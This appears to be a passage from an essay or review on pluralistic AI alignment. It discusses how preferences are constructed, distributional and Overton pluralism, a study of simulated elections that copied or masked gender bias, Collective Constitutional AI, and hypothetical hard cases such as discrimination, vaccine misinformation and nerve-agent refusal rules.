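According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct their preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them. On this view, a recorded preference is evidence about those things, and its meaning depends on the question. The same person can give different answers to "Would you enjoy this?", "Is this reply toxic?" and "What should happen, all things considered?" Datasets often combine answers to such questions without distinguishing them. In the study of sycophancy described earlier, the question about cutting working hours was about what people had done, but the answers were used in training as a guide to what a model should approve of.

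Some people also have no complete ranking to capture. The woman deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father may find neither choice better, without thinking them equal. If she thought them equally good, a small pay rise would be enough to make her stay, but it might not be. A reward model that ranks neither option higher must give them equal scores, which treats her as indifferent. If a rater like her has to pick one, the dataset records a preference she doesn't have.

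Preferences also change, and asking about them can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on this from psychology and economics. It distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be someone who has quit, so the result depends on which kind of preference a question measures. More people favour a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read the matching death rate. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more highly, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

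An assistant with millions of users could change the opinions it is supposed to match. Suppose 60% of people hold a view, and each year a tenth of the population adopts whatever answer the assistant gives them. If the assistant always gives the majority's answer, support rises to 64% after one year and 76% after five. If it gives each answer as often as people do, support stays at 60%, which is a point in favour of distributional pluralism. But if it wrongly estimates support at 70% and answers at that rate, opinion drifts towards that figure and reaches 64% after five years. The model's error has then shrunk from ten points to six because opinion moved, not because anyone improved the model, and a developer who checked it against a new survey would see the better match but not the cause.

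One response is to aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this partly works for changes in values that come from learning. It gives no guidance when people take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive situation, because their new values are no better informed than the old ones. It also moves the target further from anything a survey can measure and closer to an idealised version of people.

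Some targets are still useful despite these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Matching survey shares is less demanding than using a single score, because shares preserve disagreement and don't require anyone to rank everything. They record only how a population answered a particular question at a particular time, which is enough for a pollster but probably not for someone giving advice.

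### Whether meeting the target makes an answer legitimate

Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that matching a population's values is enough. They warn that a distributional model will often repeat a common opinion even if it is harmful, and that its randomness makes it unsuitable where a developer must control behaviour tightly. An Overton model can create false balance if its window of reasonable answers is drawn badly. A steerable model needs a list of perspectives it may adopt, and the choice of list is partly arbitrary. Their remedies bring in judgment from outside the population. For example, their definition of a reasonable answer allows "top-down restrictions" for safety.

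People's opinions on a topic also differ from their opinions on how an assistant should treat that topic. A Parisian who voted against more car-free streets may still want an assistant to explain both sides to her children, but her vote records only her opinion on the streets. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a related point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he argued for a moral conception of alignment, on which an AI system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Since people's moral beliefs differ, he looked for fair principles that they could all endorse on reflection. The distribution of answers to a survey is not such a principle, and nobody who took the survey has endorsed using it as one.

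Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that shared values are the right thing to look for. They think a society works because its members have ways to settle conflicts while continuing to disagree. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies with the setting, is often arbitrary, and changes over time. An assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. A person can consistently accept that violence in the game and object to it in the classroom, but a survey question that leaves out the setting lets them give only one answer.

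This is a good reason to specify where an assistant will work before asking anyone what it should say. Specifying the setting doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy, though, because a community can hold a settled view that treating some people badly is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, raise a different objection, that no one should simulate a population without its participation. They want members to help choose the scenarios, check the results against their own experience and contest the interpretation, rather than only be observed and modelled by others. Asking for comments once the simulation is finished doesn't count. They fear that a simulation will turn a political question into a technical one, which moves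 authority from accountable politicians to the people who built the model. Even accurate simulations worry them, because a government could use one of immigrants to plan deportations as well as to design better services.

Luo and colleagues are writing about public policy, where a simulated result can enter the official record and shape later decisions. An assistant's reply to one user has no such authority. If their demand applied in full to every user's question, it would also rule out simulation-augmented generation, since no community can meet each time someone types a query. A weaker version seems workable, in which communities help build and test the pool of simulated people before anyone uses it. Both versions concern how people took part, so closely matching survey answers doesn't satisfy either one.

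### Simulated elections that copied or hid a bias

An example helps in judging whether simulated people should share real people's faults. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) recruited 748 people online for a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. They worked in groups of four, half of them men. After a discussion, each member rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one by ranked voting. The leader's score on a further task determined the group's reward.

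Everyone also did that task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best leader. They measured what a group lost by its choice as

$$\Delta = S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{elected}},$$

and split this loss into cases where the best member had not become a candidate and cases where the group had passed that member over.

In 88 of the groups that elected a leader, people could see each other's names, avatars and pronouns. Men won 57 of these elections (65%), although men and others did not differ significantly in how well they did the task. The elected leaders scored 14.5% below the best member on average. In the other 99 groups, people appeared as animals such as "Bear", and men won 54 of the elections (55%). These groups passed over their best candidates less often, but their best members still failed to put themselves forward.

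The researchers then had three small models from spring 2025 repeat the elections. Each simulated member received a real participant's demographic details and survey answers, and read the real group's discussion instead of holding a new one. With names visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same person as the real group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and its leaders fell short of the best member by about as much as the real leaders did. GPT-4.1 Mini also matched the real choices more often than chance. Claude Haiku 3.5 did not, but its leaders scored only about 2% below its best members. Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT "mirrors" because they reproduce human bias, and Claude a "mask" because it hides that bias.

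| | Men elected, names visible | Men elected, pseudonyms | Groups where a man and a non-man tied for best, names visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 65% | 55% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57% | 73% | 93% |

These figures fit the labels only loosely. GPT, the supposed mirror, elected men exactly half the time when names were visible, so it often picked the right individuals without reproducing the overall bias. Claude elected men more often than GPT did. Claude's excellent choices may also reflect the flattening problem, with simulated people who were too alike, rather than a correction for bias. In 93% of its groups, at least one man and one other member tied for the best score, and a group with several equally good members is unlikely to elect a bad leader.

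The effect of pseudonyms is more worrying, because they brought real groups close to an even split but raised Claude's share of male leaders from 57% to 73%. Someone who used that simulation to decide whether to hide names would have got the answer backwards. The study used one exercise, one prompt template and models that are now old, so it is better evidence that such reversals can happen than of how current models behave.

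Which behaviour is better depends on the use. A company that wants to test a fairer election procedure needs a simulation that includes the bias, because otherwise the procedure has nothing to fix. But when a manager asks an assistant whom to promote, the advice should not repeat the bias. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, compares this to a tension in economics, where expected utility serves as a theory both of how people should choose and of how they do choose.

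Using one simulation for both jobs causes problems. If an assistant consults masked residents and reports that the town has no objection to a female mayor, the user learns something false about the town. A system that promises to show what people think should reproduce their views accurately, even when those views are unpleasant.

### Models as mirrors of society

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli's team bases the ethical case for simulation-augmented generation on the risk that a model will steer users to a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. They argue that this is the main danger on a normative question with no ground truth, greater than the danger of a wrong answer. A faithful picture of what others think, with a clear statement of whose views it contains, leaves the decision to the user.

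This defence largely avoids the objections about legitimacy because it doesn't claim that the majority is right or that matching a population makes an answer binding on anyone. The approach it defends also compares well with current models, which, as Kraiczy and colleagues point out, often give guidance without making clear whose viewpoints they represent. Every answer reflects some selection of views, and users are better off if they can see that selection and perhaps change it.

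But a model that only reflects a population's values still influences its users. Somebody has to choose the default population, and most users will probably keep it. The figures can also influence people, because people take up beliefs and desires partly through imitation and social norms, as Kanwal and Tran describe. An answer that opens with "seven in ten people agree" is therefore not neutral, even if it is true. The disclosure also has to make clear that the seven were simulated and how accurate such simulations have been on similar questions. Otherwise, the user would reasonably assume that somebody had asked real people.

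Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also start from users' agency but allow the model to do more. They reject both paternalism and satisfying any preference regardless of whether it is appropriate. Their solution is to rely on users' consent, so one user may authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals and another may choose one that just follows instructions. A model that only mirrored users' preferences could not give the first user what she wants. Consent settles much less, however, when the answer mainly affects somebody else.

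### Asking people for rules instead of opinions

Another reply is to ask real people how a model should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. It builds on an existing training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers then trained a model on principles that had support across opinion groups.

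This method avoids the gap between what people think about a topic and how they want an assistant to treat it, because participants voted on the assistant's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class it with methods that aim for principles of good assistance instead of preferences. They expect people to agree on such standards far more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. But people may agree on a principle such as fairness and still disagree about nearly every case it covers. The method also comes closer than any simulation to the participation that Luo and colleagues demand, but voting on short statements involves little deliberation, and a thousand Americans can't represent users elsewhere. The organisers also decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into training.

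When people disagree about a system that hardly affects anyone but its user, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no need for agreement, since different people can use different systems. This is a fair challenge to making one model represent everybody. For other cases, they suggest norms that people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. This avoids a real negotiation, but somebody has to predict what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions. So these critics of idealisation end up relying on idealised people too. Their imagined negotiators at least have to accept the rule, whereas people in a survey never hear of it, but this difference is smaller than it looks when nobody actually negotiates.

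### Three test cases

The positions come apart most clearly on hard cases, which are all hypothetical here.

A model that matches a population's values can end up supporting discrimination that the majority favours. Suppose 70% of a town's residents think landlords should be free to turn away members of a religious minority that makes up 5% of the population, and a landlord asks an assistant whether to do so. A distributional model would advise it in 70% of runs. An Overton model would list it among the reasonable views unless someone had already ruled it out. A system that consults ten simulated residents might include no one from the minority, and if it honestly disclosed their views, it would tell the landlord that most of the neighbours approve.

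Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the stronger argument in this case. They point out that if most raters are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They would give priority to the people who could be harmed, or ask whether each party could reasonably reject the rule, as the tenants plainly could. If principles are chosen by public vote, requiring support from every opinion group helps a minority only when it is large enough to show up as a group. The safeguard therefore has to be a right that the vote cannot remove.

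But if a journalist asks what the town's residents think, 70% is the correct answer, and a simulation that made them look more tolerant would hide the problem from the people trying to fix it.

Suppose a third of the population believes that the measles vaccine causes autism, which it does not. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, wide agreement is enough to make an answer reasonable, so a literal reading would count the false belief as reasonable. But they intend Overton pluralism for questions without a single established correct answer, so a developer has to look at the evidence before opinion. Simulation-augmented generation is also restricted to questions without a ground truth.

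Many real questions mix the two. Whether schools should require the vaccine depends partly on how far a state may compel parents, which no clinical trial can settle. Simulated parents who answer in free text would give reasons, some of them false. A good answer could report that many parents object because they fear autism, state that the fear is mistaken, and still present the disagreement about compulsion as a real one. The coverage score behind much of the evidence on Modular Pluralism could rate a misleading answer just as highly, because it measures only which values an answer mentions, not whether its claims are true.

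Some safety rules must apply to every response. Suppose 90% of people want an assistant to refuse instructions for making a nerve agent and 10% want it to answer. A model that matched these shares would give the instructions in one run out of ten, and anyone who asked 22 times would have a 90% chance of getting them at least once. Under steerable pluralism, a user could get them on the first try by asking for the minority's view. Bao and colleagues would first apply hard limits on safety, law and privacy, then preserve several positions only where a stable disagreement about values remains.

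The assistant's answers can't represent both sides here, so the two sides can only be represented when people make the rule. A process like Collective Constitutional AI is best suited to cases like this, because everyone has to live with the same result and can give an opinion on it directly. The rule can differ between products, as Leibo's team would stress, but within one product it can't vary with the user's opinions.

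In all three cases, somebody has to recognise what kind of question it is before any method of aggregation applies. If the model has to do this, current performance is not encouraging. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly by the researchers' standard, for example by asking whether the user had authorisation or by keeping the different parties' positions separate. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Many of the failed responses looked acceptable and could have passed an ordinary test of helpfulness or safety.
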